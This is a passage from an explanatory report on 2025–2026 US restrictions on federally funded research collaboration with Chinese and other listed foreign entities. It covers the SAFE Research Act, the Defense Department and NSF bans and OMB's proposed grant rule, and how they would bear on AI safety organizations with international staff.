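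A hostile foreign entity had to be based in China, Russia, Iran or North Korea, or in a territory such as Hong Kong, and meet one of three tests: it appeared on any of 12 restricted-party lists, it took part in a foreign talent program, or it was subject to its government's "jurisdiction or influence" and supported any of many functions, from weapons development and censorship to work on critical technologies. Every organization in China is subject to Chinese jurisdiction, so for organizations there the third test depended only on what they did. A university that had never appeared on a list could arguably meet it by running an AI laboratory.

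The ban on collaborators' ties would have affected the most people. The act counted as a "covered research collaborator" anyone in or affiliated with an organization in the four countries who had done joint research, written a paper or shared a grant with the applicant in the past five years. It also counted graduate students and postdocs whom the applicant had formally advised. A professor who wrote a single paper in 2024 with a colleague at Beihang, a listed university, could not have won a federal science award until 2029 without a waiver, whatever the paper was about.

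The act exempted past ties that ended within 90 days of its enactment. That would have helped a scientist willing to resign a visiting post in China, but not this professor, because she cannot end her co-author's employment at Beihang.

The prohibition was also ambiguous because it referred to an applicant's "research collaborator(s)", without the word "covered" that appears in the definition. If the definition did not apply, a co-author in Paris with a visiting post at Beihang might have disqualified the applicant too.

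Researchers also could not have kept such ties while the grant ran. For five years afterward, they would have needed written permission from a senior agency official before sharing unpublished results, or even "expertise" related to the award, with a hostile entity. Their universities would have had to certify each year that nobody had done so. Applicants would also have had to disclose five years of travel to the four countries and of conferences held by organizations there.

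A separate provision would have cut off all Defense Department funding to any university that had a partnership with a hostile entity. Partnerships included teaching agreements and, in some cases, support for Chinese student associations. An engineering department could therefore have lost its defense grants because of an exchange program elsewhere in the university. Agency heads could have waived either ban, case by case, if they judged that a waiver was in the national security interest.

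### Why it passed the House and failed in December

The House adopted the act in September 2025 as part of the annual defense bill, so it did not have to pass as a separate bill. The science committees had not worked through the act first. Zhang (2025) reported in *House Proposes Banning Federal Funds for Researchers with 'Hostile' Foreign Ties* that the House passed the full bill along party lines, while the Senate passed its own version, without the act, with bipartisan support.

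Moolenaar justified the act by citing three investigations by his committee into Defense Department-funded papers written with Chinese partners, joint institutes with ties to China's military, and federal money that supported Chinese graduate students.

The Association of American Universities and the Association of Public and Land-Grant Universities asked the armed services committees to drop the proposal. They argued that its definitions would force every university to cut ties with many foreign institutions to keep federal funding, and that its disclosure rules duplicated and sometimes contradicted existing ones. They also pointed out that agencies were losing many of the staff who handled research security. Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House Science Committee, objected that a ban on teaching relationships contradicted the exemptions in the 2022 CHIPS and Science Act. Such a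 ban is hard to reconcile with the act, which protects open exchanges.

The act had no counterpart in the Senate bill, and negotiators left it out of the final text released on 7 December 2025. *What the NDAA Holds in Store for Science* (McKenzie, 2025) reports that they also removed two other bans. The Senate's ban would have stopped universities with Defense-funded research from signing contracts with foreign entities of concern, starting in 2027. The House's ban would have barred lead scientists on defense projects from working with such entities for three years. The negotiators therefore seem to have resisted broad new bans on university partnerships in general, not only Moolenaar's drafting.

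They did keep a much narrower limit, section 215, which extends an existing provision for a year. It bars the Department of Defense from giving a university fiscal 2026 money for the specific purpose of collaborating on fundamental research with an institution on the Section 1286 list or with its employees. An assistant secretary can waive the limit for an individual grant.

Fiscal 2026 ended on 30 September, but section 215 still applies to any of that year's money the Department has not spent. The defense act for fiscal 2027 is the obvious place for Congress to extend the limit to later years' money or to revive a wider ban.

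### The Defense Department's own ban

Within weeks, the Department of Defense went further than Congress. On 8 January 2026, its research chief, Emil Michael, announced a new research security policy. Among other measures, it ended fundamental research awards to companies on the Section 1260H list of Chinese military companies, according to Defence Connect's *US Department of War moves to protect research, prevent foreign influence*.

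The Department of War's decision matrix, which followed in March, lists the wider prohibition separately from what the law requires. Under that prohibition, universities may not use the Department's money for fundamental research in collaboration with, or "using equipment from", an organization on any of 13 lists. Section 215 covers one of those lists and does not mention equipment. The wider ban rests on the Department's own memoranda, so a later administration could withdraw it without Congress. The ban is also hard to reconcile with NSDD-189, Reagan's directive on open research, because it has no basis in statute.

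The matrix narrows the ban by defining collaboration as research with a listed organization or its employees that is planned in the proposal, so a past paper with a Beihang professor does not trigger the ban.

According to the University of Illinois' *Department of Defense (DoW) Updated Risk Matrix*, the changes would take effect by 8 May. A month later, the Department added about 188 organizations to the Section 1260H list. The equipment ban covers things scientists already own, according to Michigan State University's *Updated DoD/DoW §1260H List*. A robotics laboratory that lawfully bought a drone in 2023 would have to stop using it on Defense-funded work if the Department added its maker to the list in 2026.

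In August 2026 the Department of War ordered 30 American universities and other academic institutions to audit their academic, financial and research ties with organizations on the Section 1286 list and with what it called rebranded Confucius Institutes. Each had to assess whether sensitive or export-controlled research was exposed, adopt a mitigation plan that included ending "problematic partnerships", and report by 31 August. The Department said that institutions had to comply to stay eligible for future federal research funding.

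This order closely resembled the provision that Congress had dropped from the SAFE Research Act. It applied to a university's ties in general, including those that no defense grant had paid for, and carried a threat to the university's funding. The deadline was short for a large university, where individual departments often make their own agreements with foreign partners. The Department also threatened federal funding in general, although it awards only its own grants.

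Peck (2026) reported in *Academic institutions sever foreign research ties to comply with Pentagon order* on 19 October that institutions had cut ties in response. The audits produced more than 80 termination-related actions. This is clear evidence that the threat worked, but weaker evidence that security improved, because a lapsed student exchange and a joint radar laboratory count equally in that total. Universities also had good reason to end harmless agreements if defending them would put much larger grants at risk.

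### The bills of May 2026

Moolenaar returned with a simpler bill in 2026, the *Securing Innovation and Research from Adversaries Act*. Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, introduced the Senate version as S. 4525 on 14 May, and Moolenaar introduced a nearly identical House version as H.R. 8901 five days later. Each went to a committee.

The new bills bar anyone from using money from a federal research award to collaborate on research with a listed organization or a person associated with one. They have no five-year look-back and do not disqualify anyone because of a co-author's job. The professor with the 2024 Beihang paper could apply for a grant, but she could not use it to write another paper with the same colleague.

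In other respects the bills are broader than the SAFE Research Act. They apply to everyone who takes part in a federal award, including nonprofits, companies, subrecipients and graduate students. They also define research collaboration as "any activity conducted as part of a federally funded research award", and give co-authorship, data sharing, access to software and joint supervision of students as examples.

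Their lists are also broader. Both bills include the Commerce Department's Unverified List, which names organizations whose legitimacy American officials have been unable to confirm. Being on it is not a finding of wrongdoing. Both bills also cover any other list that the president or one of three cabinet secretaries uses to restrict dealings for reasons of national security, foreign policy or human rights, so the ban could grow without another vote in Congress.

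The waiver is less strict than in 2025. An agency head could allow a collaboration that is essential to a clearly defined scientific or public health purpose and has no reasonable substitute. Joint work on a shared risk from AI might qualify, but the agency head would have to defend each waiver to Congress within 30 days, which gives an official who expects a hostile hearing little reason to sign one.

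### NSF's letter, clause by clause

On 8 July 2026, without waiting for a new law, NSF published a letter to the research community titled *Prohibition on Collaborations with Restricted Entities* (26-022). According to the letter, mitigation is no longer sufficient for projects involving organizations on the lists in its Appendix A. For those organizations, the prohibition replaces the project-by-project judgment of NSF's TRUST framework.

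NSF's Appendix A has 12 lists, according to RPI's *General Research Security Requirements* and Ohio State University's *NSF announces intent to prohibit funds used on select restricted party lists*. The figure of 13 that also appears in university guidance is for the Department of Defense. NSF describes its ban as aligned with the Department's, but the two sets of lists do not match exactly. According to UCSF, NSF's appendix draws on U.S. Customs and Border Protection, which keeps none of the Department's 13 lists. A university with grants from both agencies therefore has to check partners against both sets.

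The first clause bars the use of NSF money for any grant or contract "if the purpose is to conduct research in collaboration with" a listed organization or its employees. Unlike the Defense Department's version, which applies to universities, NSF's applies to any organization, including nonprofits. The word "purpose" suggests that NSF meant to bar planned partnerships, not a chance contribution from someone at a listed institution.

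The second clause bars senior/key personnel from holding a post at a listed organization, or receiving research support from one, during an NSF award. This is a conduct limit, since it applies even if the post is unrelated to the NSF project and no federal money pays for it. The letter makes no exception for unpaid titles. Senior/key personnel also may not collaborate with a listed organization or its employees on research that their NSF award funds.

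A scientist at an AI safety nonprofit who was to lead an NSF project on testing language models would have to give up an honorary title at Beihang before the award began. But she could still write a paper with a Beihang colleague, using a foundation's money, if she kept it separate from the NSF project.

Mervis (2026), in *New NSF Policy Would Ban Most Collaborations With Chinese Scientists*, described a ban on collaboration between every scientist NSF funds and nearly all Chinese research institutions. The letter is narrower because it does not cover separately funded joint work and applies only to listed institutions. These include hundreds of leading Chinese universities and laboratories, but Mervis noted that a few prominent ones, such as Tsinghua University, were missing when NSF made its announcement. The Department of Defense released a new Section 1286 list later that month, so a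 partner's status may have changed since early July.

Once the clause on posts is part of NSF's standard award terms, a paid post at a listed Chinese university could count as a malign talent program and disqualify the researcher at other agencies too.

The third clause requires two certifications with every proposal, one from the senior/key personnel and one from the official who signs for their organization. The organization must also find and deal with prohibited activities before it spends NSF money. Steptoe's *New NSF Policy on Collaborations with Restricted Entities Raises Significant Compliance Risks* warns that a false certification could lead to a suit under the False Claims Act. The law firm advises universities to stop letting professors prepare NSF applications on their own and to have a central office review them, but an eight-person nonprofit has no such office.

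### What counts as collaboration

The letter does not define "collaboration", which makes the certifications risky to sign. RPI, a technical university in New York State, tells its researchers to assume the term includes coauthoring papers from NSF-funded work with employees of a listed institution and sharing unpublished results in a joint effort. Steptoe adds visiting scholars and large multi-institution projects as possible cases, and thinks even buying a standard research tool from a listed company could raise a question.

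Co-authorship will probably cause the most trouble. According to the Chinese-language news site 华侨网 (2026), Kevin Wozniak of COGR told *Science* that co-authorship does not necessarily amount to collaboration, although NIH treats it as one sign of prohibited collaboration. A scientist might supply a dataset to an international paper and never speak to the author from a listed university.

Open-source AI research raises the same problem. An NSF-funded team might publish a set of safety tests online, and an engineer at a listed company might find an error and send in a correction. The team would then have to choose between leaving the error in place and accepting a correction that arguably makes the engineer a collaborator on NSF-funded research.

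NSF could settle much of this by adopting the Defense Department's definition, which depends only on the plans in the proposal. That would fit the word "purpose" in NSF's first clause and NSF's stated aim of consistency. The broader definition in H.R. 8901 would cover nearly everything in these examples. Until NSF chooses a definition, careful universities will tend to apply the broad reading, much as managers at NASA's Ames center did when they turned away Chinese astronomers whom the law did not exclude.

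### Whether NSF's ban is in force

NSF's letter gave advance notice of the ban but did not put it into effect. It says NSF intends to start the ban in fiscal 2027, when either its new grant guide, now titled the Draft Guidance on Financial Assistance, or a related purchasing policy takes effect. Georgia Tech's *Foreign Influence* gives the date as 1 October 2026, which is the first day of that fiscal year, but the letter sets no date. USC's *NSF Announces Upcoming Policy Restricting Collaborations with Certain Foreign Entities* (2026) told researchers in July that they did not need to act immediately.

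NSF delayed the grant guide while OMB rewrites the Uniform Guidance, and Congress has frozen OMB's proposal until 11 December 2026. As of early December, the ban therefore still appears to be a plan rather than a term of NSF awards. Steptoe found it unclear whether NSF would apply the ban to existing awards, though agencies often apply new requirements only to new proposals and some renewals.

However, some applicants may have faced the ban early. Washburn (2026), in *DoD, NSF update policies on restricted entities*, told researchers at the University of Nebraska–Lincoln on 2 September that NSF had already begun using the restrictions in certain proposal and award reviews. NSF can ask for mitigation in individual cases under TRUST, so it may not need the new policy to press an applicant to drop a listed partner, but the applicant would be negotiating over a rule that NSF had not yet adopted.

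### The dispute over the bans

Moolenaar called NSF's policy commendable and common sense, and urged other agencies to copy it, according to 华侨网. He argues that American taxpayers should not help build China's military and that milder rules have failed. The best evidence for this is his committee's count of Defense-funded papers with Chinese partners, though many of them probably came from older awards. Case-by-case review also led to inconsistent results, which a common list should reduce. It is also odd for one department to require a license for exports to Beihang while another pays for research with Beihang's staff.

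NSF's own reasoning is less convincing. It argues that mitigation is insufficient because the government has already found these organizations' behavior serious enough to restrict. But the lists were drawn up for other purposes, as UCSF points out. One list the Defense Department uses names companies linked to forced labor in Xinjiang. Those links may be a good reason to refuse the companies' goods, but they do little to show whether a joint computer science paper would leak anything. NSF also based its decision on the listings, not on any finding that mitigation had failed in the projects it had reviewed.

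The university associations accept that some collaborations should be off limits. They argue that Americans gain more from other joint work with China, in fields such as global health, than they would from cutting all ties. They also say project-by-project review lets American scientists see what China is doing in technologies where it is moving ahead. This argument has grown stronger as Chinese science has improved, and it applies to AI, where the best openly downloadable models are Chinese. It is weaker where, as JASON found, Beijing restricts what Chinese partners can share.

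Peter Michelson, a Stanford physicist who had organized hundreds of colleagues against Moolenaar's earlier legislation, told *Science* that NSF's policy and OMB's proposal would only harm American science. Denis Simon, a former executive at Duke Kunshan University in China, feared that NSF had given Moolenaar a way to put anyone on the prohibited list. Congress does not control most of the lists, but it can press the departments that do.

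The Asian American Scholar Forum, an advocacy group, told Congress that the SAFE Research Act's breadth would invite arbitrary or biased enforcement, and that scientists of Chinese descent would suffer most. A ban on named institutions leaves officials less room for bias than a review of each person's ties, though the vagueness of "collaboration" leaves them some discretion. Like the talent program test, the ban will still most affect researchers who studied in China, since they have former classmates and teachers at listed universities.

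Moolenaar's committee has also quarreled with NSF over its SECURE program. The University of Washington leads the program's center, which helps other institutions judge foreign risks and produced the condensed training module. The dispute concerns the university's own work with Chinese institutions. In 2023, for example, researchers there and at the University of California, Riverside, published an Arctic study with a center at the Ocean University of China and credited a NASA grant. Given the Wolf Amendment, NASA has reason to ask about that paper. A university that advises others on compliance should be able to account for its own compliance, but the paper is not evidence that SECURE's training or advice is poor.

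## 2026: the proposal to restrict foreign collaboration in every federal grant

The bans at NASA, NSF and the Department of Defense each apply only to that agency's awards. On 29 May 2026, OMB proposed to restrict foreign collaboration in all federal grants by rewriting the Uniform Guidance. Another 41 agencies and departments joined the proposal, according to the Congressional Research Service's *May 2026 Proposed Rule on Uniform Guidance for Federal Grants* (2026). The proposal is not in force, and Congress has barred OMB from finalizing it before 11 December 2026.

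Two sections of the rewrite deal directly with foreign ties. Section 200.220 would stop grant money from supporting work with certain countries and organizations. Section 200.202(e) would limit research funding for foreign partners in any country, including allies. Most of the rewrite deals with other matters, such as giving political appointees the final say over grants.

The proposal would also turn the Uniform Guidance into regulation. Agencies have so far adopted OMB's text through their own regulations. After this joint rulemaking, OMB's later amendments would apply automatically at all participating agencies. OMB would still have to seek public comment, but it could then widen a restriction on foreign partners across the government on a single date.

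### Which partners section 200.220 covers

The section bars recipients and subrecipients from using federal funds to support any "bilateral or multilateral collaboration, agreement, program, or activity" with a covered foreign country or entity. As OMB defines it, a covered foreign country is one that a statute, executive order or other federal law designates as

- a foreign adversary;
- a country of particular concern; or
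- a country subject to sanctions or restrictions relating to national security, defense or intelligence activities.

A covered foreign entity is an organization that meets any one of these tests:

- a covered country owns or controls it, or it acts on that country's behalf;
- a federal agency identifies it as an "entity of particular concern" on a list kept under a statute, such as a defense authorization act or the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, the main sanctions law;
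- it is affiliated with a covered country's military, intelligence or security services.

The definitions do not name any countries. China would clearly qualify, but it is unclear which other countries would. The State Department already uses "country of particular concern" for governments that commit severe violations of religious freedom, and has applied the label to Saudi Arabia and Pakistan as well as China. If OMB means that label, a grant for desalination research with a Saudi state university would need an exception. The wording on sanctions and restrictions is even looser, because it does not specify how severe a restriction must be.

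The test of ownership or control matters most for universities. China's leading universities are public, so the section would cover them even if they were on no restricted-party list. Tsinghua University, which was missing from NSF's lists in July, would almost certainly be covered. Whether the section would cover a private Chinese company on no list depends on how much state influence counts as control, which OMB does not define.

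The definitions also do not mention individuals. A Chinese citizen who works at an American university is not a covered entity, so employing that person on a grant would not break the rule. It is less clear how the rule would treat a professor at Tsinghua who joins a paper without any agreement between the two universities. NSF and the Department of Defense expressly include employees of listed institutions in their bans, but OMB does not. A cautious university would probably assume working with the professor means working with Tsinghua, as NASA does under the Wolf Amendment.

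### Which costs it covers, and the exceptions

The prohibition applies whether the money pays for program activities, research, technical assistance, travel or indirect costs (overhead), which help cover buildings, administration and other shared services. A university could therefore break the rule without sending money abroad, by using grant money to fly its own staff to a joint meeting or to run the office that organized it.

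The word "multilateral" makes section 200.220 stricter than NASA's ban. NASA generally allows a joint paper with Chinese authors if a researcher from a third country, such as Canada, is also an author, but under section 200.220 the third country would make no difference.

The section is milder than NSF's planned ban in another respect, because it limits spending but not the posts that researchers hold. OMB states in its explanation that recipients may still use non-federal funds to collaborate with foreign partners. The proposed text does not repeat this assurance, but it restricts only federal money, so OMB's reading seems safe.

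An agency could allow an exception if a federal statute expressly authorizes the activity, or if the agency head or a designee finds that the activity poses no risk to national security and is in the national interest.

The second route is more flexible than the waiver for essential research in Moolenaar's 2026 bill. But an official would have to find that the activity poses no risk, which would be hard to do for almost any joint research with China. The section also sets no procedure for requesting an exception and no deadline for an answer.

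### One workshop, paid for in two ways

Suppose a university in Illinois has a federal award to study how to test AI systems for dangerous behavior. It plans to co-host a two-day workshop on testing methods in Chicago with a Chinese public university, which will pay for its own staff's travel. The table shows how section 200.220 would probably apply to the remaining costs.

| Cost | If the federal award pays | If a private gift pays |
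|---|---|---|
| Room and meals | Barred | Allowed |
| Flights for the American speakers | Barred | Allowed |
| Two weeks of a coordinator's salary | Barred | Allowed, if the gift covers those two weeks |
| The workshop's share of overhead | Barred | Allowed, if non-federal money covers it |

If the award pays, the university needs an exception from its funding agency, even though no American money reaches China. Inviting Oxford as a third host would not change this.

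If a private donor pays, the workshop can go ahead, but the university has to keep the gift separate from the federal award. This is harder for staff time than for the room and flights, because the coordinator may already be working full time on the award and the professor in charge may be drawing a summer salary from it. The university would have to charge their workshop hours to the gift and keep records to prove it. If the participants later wrote a joint paper about experiments that the award had paid for, federal money would arguably be supporting the collaboration again.

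The gift would also not remove restrictions that come from elsewhere, such as NSF's planned limit on posts at listed institutions.

The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) advises institutions to review their collaborations with countries such as China, Russia and Iran even where no direct federal funding is involved. This is sensible because federal overhead money can support a project that has no federal grant of its own. But a university that finds the accounting too troublesome may cancel a privately funded workshop, and the rule would then stop work that OMB says it does not restrict.

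### Research money for partners in any country

Section 200.202(e) would apply to research and development awards whether or not the foreign country involved is hostile. Agencies would have to make these awards to organizations formed under American law, to the extent that existing law permits. They could fund a foreign organization directly only if a statute expressly authorized it or if a senior appointee found a compelling interest for the agency's mission, the administration's priorities and the United States.

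American recipients could still bring in foreign subrecipients and contractors. The section says so explicitly, but it also tells agencies to apply a "domestic-first framework". Under this framework, a project may include an "international element", such as work done abroad or by a foreign organization, only if the agency finds it justified, consistent with the program's objectives and in the national interest. Agencies would consider

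- whether the foreign part is necessary to the project's scientific goals;
- whether it gives access to expertise, facilities, data, study populations or conditions that are not reasonably available in the United States;
- how likely it is to strengthen American science;
- whether the foreign site could do the work as well as a domestic recipient.

A laboratory in Toronto could therefore keep its subaward on an AI project if the American university explained why the work had to happen there. That should be easy if the laboratory has an unusual dataset, but if it just has a good researcher whom a professor at the university has worked with for years, the agency could reasonably answer that someone in the United States could do the job.

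These criteria resemble NIH's current ones, but OMB would leave subawards available and make direct awards the exception, the reverse of what NIH has just done. If the proposal became final as written, NIH would apparently need a statute or a senior appointee's finding of compelling interest to keep making its new linked awards to foreign partners.

OMB says the section would align research money with national priorities and give applicants consistent expectations while leaving agencies flexible. It would probably improve consistency in one way, because every agency would consider the same factors. But each agency would judge those factors by its own view of the national interest, so two agencies could still treat the same partner in Toronto differently.

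### Staff, affiliates and records

Several smaller changes would also affect organizations with staff or partners abroad.

**Employment checks.** Recipients and subrecipients would have to use E-Verify, a Department of Homeland Security system that checks whether a person may legally work in the United States. They would have to check employees and contractors who are hired in the United States, or work there, under a federal award. A foreign researcher with a valid work visa should pass, and a colleague working from London would not need a check. If E-Verify issued a final notice that it could not confirm someone's eligibility, the employer would have to report the notice and show that it had responded properly, or risk losing the award. OMB notes that federal contractors have used E-Verify for more than 15 years.

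**Fixed amount subawards** pay a partner an agreed sum regardless of what the work costs. They require little financial reporting, which suits a small foreign institute that doesn't keep its accounts to American standards. OMB would abolish them because it thinks they weaken oversight. An institute in Nairobi that can now agree to deliver a dataset for $40,000 would have to document what it spent. Fixed amount subawards made before the rule took effect would continue.

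**Affiliates.** A recipient could no longer treat grant money sent to a legally separate affiliate as an internal transfer. For example, an American nonprofit with a sister organization in Britain would have to classify each payment to it as a subaward or a contract and meet the requirements for that category.

OMB "strongly" encourages recipients to store electronic records in the United States but does not require them to, so an organization that keeps its files on a European server would not be breaking the rule.

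Under the proposal, agencies judging an applicant's risk would consider whether it had complied with section 117 of the Higher Education Act, which requires universities to disclose foreign gifts and contracts. A university with poor records of its foreign donors could have trouble winning an unrelated grant.

### The dispute over the proposal

OMB justifies section 200.220 mainly by citing the Wolf Amendment. It argues that Congress has already recognized the risk of working with China at some agencies, and that a uniform rule would reduce that risk at all of them. OMB included overhead and travel so that recipients could not avoid the restriction by changing how they charge costs.

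The point about overhead is fair, because money is easy to move between budgets and a ban that covered only direct research costs would be easy to avoid. The Wolf Amendment is weaker support, because Congress kept that ban narrow and in 2025 dropped the much broader SAFE Research Act. In its explanation of the section, OMB also cites no case in which a collaboration funded by another agency harmed national security. Such cases exist, as the House Select Committee on China has argued, but OMB did not use them to justify applying the limit to every kind of grant.

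Agencies could keep their own additional requirements under the proposal, so it would not replace the differing lists at NSF and the Department of Defense with a single, simpler rule. A university with a Defense grant would have to check a Chinese partner against both the Department's 13 lists and OMB's definitions.

Opponents also question whether OMB has the power to issue these rules. OMB relies mainly on statutes that let it set financial management policy and promote the consistent use of grants. According to Roll Call's *Critics mount offensive against change to federal grant rules* (2026), the law firm Arnold & Porter wrote that it was "not obvious" that these statutes allow binding regulations on everything in the proposal. That doubt seems especially relevant to section 200.220, because a limit on which countries scientists may work with fits financial management less well than rules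 about how recipients account for money. Without a clear basis in statute, the section would also conflict with NSDD-189, the 1985 directive on open research.

Objections in Congress have mostly concerned who controls spending. Senate Democrats told OMB director Russell Vought that the rule would replace Congress's decisions with the president's preferences. Susan Collins, the Maine Republican who chairs the Senate Appropriations Committee, wrote that it would burden small and rural communities and undermine scientific research. Supporters quoted by Roll Call also focused on provisions other than the restriction on foreign collaboration. Jonathan Butcher of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, welcomed the changes to peer review, and other conservatives liked the limits on diversity programs.

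OMB expects the rule's administrative costs to be modest. Critics respond that OMB could not quantify them. For the foreign provisions, much of the cost would be staff time spent checking partners against definitions that name no countries, separating overhead, and writing requests for exceptions.

### Whether it would mean decoupling from China

The proposal would nearly end federally funded joint projects with Chinese public universities and state laboratories. The ban covers almost all of these institutions, applies at every participating agency and cannot be avoided by working through a third country. Such a project could proceed only under an exception, which officials would have little incentive to grant.

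The proposal would not cut nearly all ties between American and Chinese science. American researchers could still work with Chinese colleagues using private funding, and nothing in the section penalizes them for past papers or for positions in China. They could also read Chinese papers and download Chinese AI models, since using publicly available work is not obviously a collaboration. Chinese students and staff could still work on American grants.

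How much researchers could use this freedom depends on their field. A computer scientist with foundation money for AI safety could plausibly run a separate project with a Chinese partner. An epidemiologist whose salary, laboratory and students all depend on NIH has almost no other resources for such a project, so a limit on federal spending would come close to a ban on working with China.

### The comment record

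People submitted 496,769 comments during the 45-day period that ended on 13 July, according to Roll Call. This total is the best measure of the public response, because the lower totals in other accounts count only the comments that the government had published or reviewed. The government's website had published just over 54,000 by 17 July. *Congress Delays OMB Grantmaking Rule with Stopgap Funding Bill* (Zhang, 2026) reports that OMB had reviewed almost 165,000 by the start of September.

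Tech Policy Press, a nonprofit publication, used AI to analyze 51,000 of the published comments and found that 94 percent opposed the rule. This shows strong opposition among commenters, but it is a poor guide to wider opinion because the advocacy group Stand Up for Science had organized opponents. The analysis covered only about a tenth of the comments. Its result also applies to the whole rule, so a commenter who objected to political control of cancer grants counts as an opponent even if they favored the limits on work with China.

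### How Congress froze the rule

OMB had planned for the rule to take effect on 1 October 2026, the first day of the fiscal year. In June, House Republicans twice rejected amendments to block it from Rosa DeLauro, the senior Democrat on the House Appropriations Committee. The Senate then included a provision to block the rule in the stopgap bill that Congress needed to keep the government open, and passed the bill 90 to 6 on 8 August.

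The House had already passed its own stopgap without the provision blocking the OMB grant rule. On 31 August, a coalition that included the American Institute of Biological Sciences (AIBS) urged House appropriators to accept the Senate's version, according to AIBS's *105 Organizations Urge House to Pass Continuing Resolution Blocking OMB Grant Rule* (2026). The House accepted it the next day by 370 to 48, and President Trump signed the bill on 2 September.

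Under section 157 of the stopgap law, OMB may not issue the rule or make it final through 11 December, and the same goes for any "substantially similar" rule. If OMB had issued the rule before the president signed the bill, it would have had no force until the same date, according to Nonprofit Brief's *The Grant Rule Freeze Is Now Law* (2026). Until then, the 2024 version of the Uniform Guidance still governs federal awards.

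The block covered the entire rule and was part of a bill to fund the government, so the lopsided votes do not show that Congress rejected the limits on foreign collaboration. Some members who voted for the bill may well support section 200.220, much as the House supported the SAFE Research Act in 2025.

### What agencies can still do themselves

Stuart Shapiro, a public policy scholar at Rutgers University, told Zhang that OMB staff could apparently keep finalizing the proposal's text and drafting answers to the comments despite Section 157. The rule could therefore be ready soon after the freeze ends.

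It is also unclear whether the freeze applies to other agencies that adopt similar provisions on their own. NSF's draft grant guide raised this question because it borrowed provisions from OMB's proposal, including those on ending awards and paying for publication. Krystal Toups of COGR thought NSF could legally go ahead, though NSF had indicated it would hold a second comment period first. Kei Koizumi of the Union of Concerned Scientists called going ahead "wildly premature" while Congress or the courts might still block OMB's rule.

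NSF has since removed the provisions that were based only on OMB's proposal, according to AIBS's *Ask Congress to Extend the Block on the Proposed OMB Grants Rule* (2026), published on 18 November. This does not by itself end NSF's separately announced plan to ban collaboration with listed institutions, which NSF justified on other grounds.

Other agencies were still writing parts of the proposal into their own policies in November, and a coalition of research, university, nonprofit and local government groups asked Congress to intervene. AIBS does not name the agencies or say whether they were copying the foreign collaboration sections. An agency that copied those sections would still need a legal basis under the current Uniform Guidance, and a recipient told to follow section 200.220 now can ask for that basis.

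### The position before 11 December

The freeze ends on 11 December unless Congress renews it. As the deadline approached, none of the proposed funding bills included a renewal, according to the advocacy page *Urge Congress to Block the OMB Rule and Support Science*. Congress could add one to another stopgap or to the full-year spending bills. If it passes a funding bill without a renewal, the government stays open and OMB can finish the rule.

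Vought has said OMB will not put the rule into effect before 1 January 2027. Agencies usually publish a rule 30 days before it takes effect, so a rule published just after the freeze would normally take effect in mid-January at the earliest. OMB could also change the foreign collaboration sections in response to comments, and opponents have said they are preparing to sue.

The proposal would apply to new awards and to amendments made after it took effect, according to Ropes & Gray. A researcher partway through a five-year project could therefore come under section 200.220 the next time the agency amended the award, for example to add another year's funding.

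## AI safety organizations with international staff under the rules of 2026

OMB's proposal, like the agency rules before it, would apply only to organizations that take federal money. Many of the best-known AI safety organizations take little or none. The rules matter most to groups that want a federal award, join a university's project or do part of their research abroad.

### Who holds federal awards

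It is hard to measure how much federal money AI safety organizations receive. USAspending.gov, the government's public record of its awards, lists recipients and amounts but has no category for AI safety. The organizations' own funding pages are more useful, although some leave out small sums.

METR is a nonprofit that studies whether AI developers are on track to lose control of their most advanced systems. Donations pay for most of its work. It names the UK's AI Security Institute among its supporters and earns a small part of its income from a contract with the European AI Office. It names no US agency as a funder. METR belongs to a consortium run by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), but membership is not a funding award.

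Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, has worked for the British science ministry, the British research agency ARIA and the European AI Office. Epoch AI's *Funders* page lists no US agency, though it omits donations below $70,000 and may omit contracts below $30,000. FAR.AI, a technical research group with a base in Berkeley, received commitments of more than $30 million in 2025. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) lists no federal agency among the group's principal supporters.

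SecureBio, a Massachusetts nonprofit that works on biological risks, including those from AI, has a federal agreement to develop tests of what AI models can do in chemistry and biology. NIST chose it and four other organizations for this work in August 2025, according to NIST's *Develop Evaluations and Benchmarks for Assessing Chemical and Biological Capabilities* (2025). The agreements have a total ceiling of $3 million and can run for up to five years. They set the terms for future orders but don't guarantee any, so the ceiling does not show how much SecureBio has earned.

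NIST's AI center, CAISI, uses this work to test models before their release, according to Intelligence Community News' *NIST CAISI awards Signature Science BOA*. CAISI is buying a service, so grant rules do not apply. OMB's proposal would not change that because it does not cover procurement contracts, as Potomac Law's *Major Overhaul Affecting Federal Grant Recipients* explains.

Federal grants for AI safety have gone mainly to universities. NSF awarded $10.9 million to 11 university-led projects under its Safe Learning-Enabled Systems program, including one that stress-tested software for self-driving vehicles and another on the theory of generative AI safety. The last deadline in NSF's *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023) was in January 2024. AI Forge, a newer program from DARPA and NSF, is also for university-led projects, at about $750,000 to $3 million each, according to the grant-software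 company Granted.

Nonprofits can win much larger awards. According to Granted, NSF awarded about $75 million in 2025 to the Allen Institute for AI, a Seattle nonprofit that builds open models and does not work mainly on safety. The low level of federal funding for AI safety nonprofits therefore seems to result more from what agencies have chosen to fund and which groups have applied than from any rule that excludes nonprofits.

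No public source appears to count the foreign nationals or visa holders at these groups. METR names 25 technical staff on its website but does not give their nationalities. FAR.AI, which planned to grow from 15 researchers to more than 30, hires without regard to citizenship or immigration status, according to *We are committed to transparency*. Some groups also work in several countries. GovAI, a policy research group that began in Oxford, used a new London office in 2025 and planned to expand its presence in Washington in 2026.

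### Foreign ties and foreign passports

Suppose two researchers at a California nonprofit apply to NSF together. One is a Chinese citizen who earned a doctorate in Beijing, left in 2021 and has no foreign post or funding. The other is an American with an unpaid visiting title at a Chinese university that is on a restricted-party list.

NSF's two disclosure forms do not ask for citizenship. A Chinese researcher, for example, may have a doctorate to list but no foreign ties to report. An American with a visiting title at a listed institution has to disclose it, and would have to give it up under NSF's planned ban on posts at such institutions. An organization therefore cannot tell from its staff's citizenship alone whether it has a research security problem.

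Federal law also forbids discrimination by national origin in these policies. Prabhakar also required large institutions to certify that they protect the rights of researchers, students and support staff. Small groups do not have to certify this, but ordinary employment law still limits their power to reject applicants because of where they were born.

The deemed export rule can require a license before a foreign employee sees controlled technology, depending on the employee's nationality. US permanent residents are exempt. The rule does not cover most AI safety research, because the researchers intend to publish it.

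Tests of unreleased models are a harder case because work that a group is not allowed to publish is generally not fundamental research. FAR.AI says it may sign nondisclosure agreements and often cannot comment on such tests. If an AI company gave a group controlled technical details of a model, an employee from China might need a license to see them, even if the group had no federal grant. The employee could usually use the model through an ordinary online interface without a license, because that would not give them the underlying technology.

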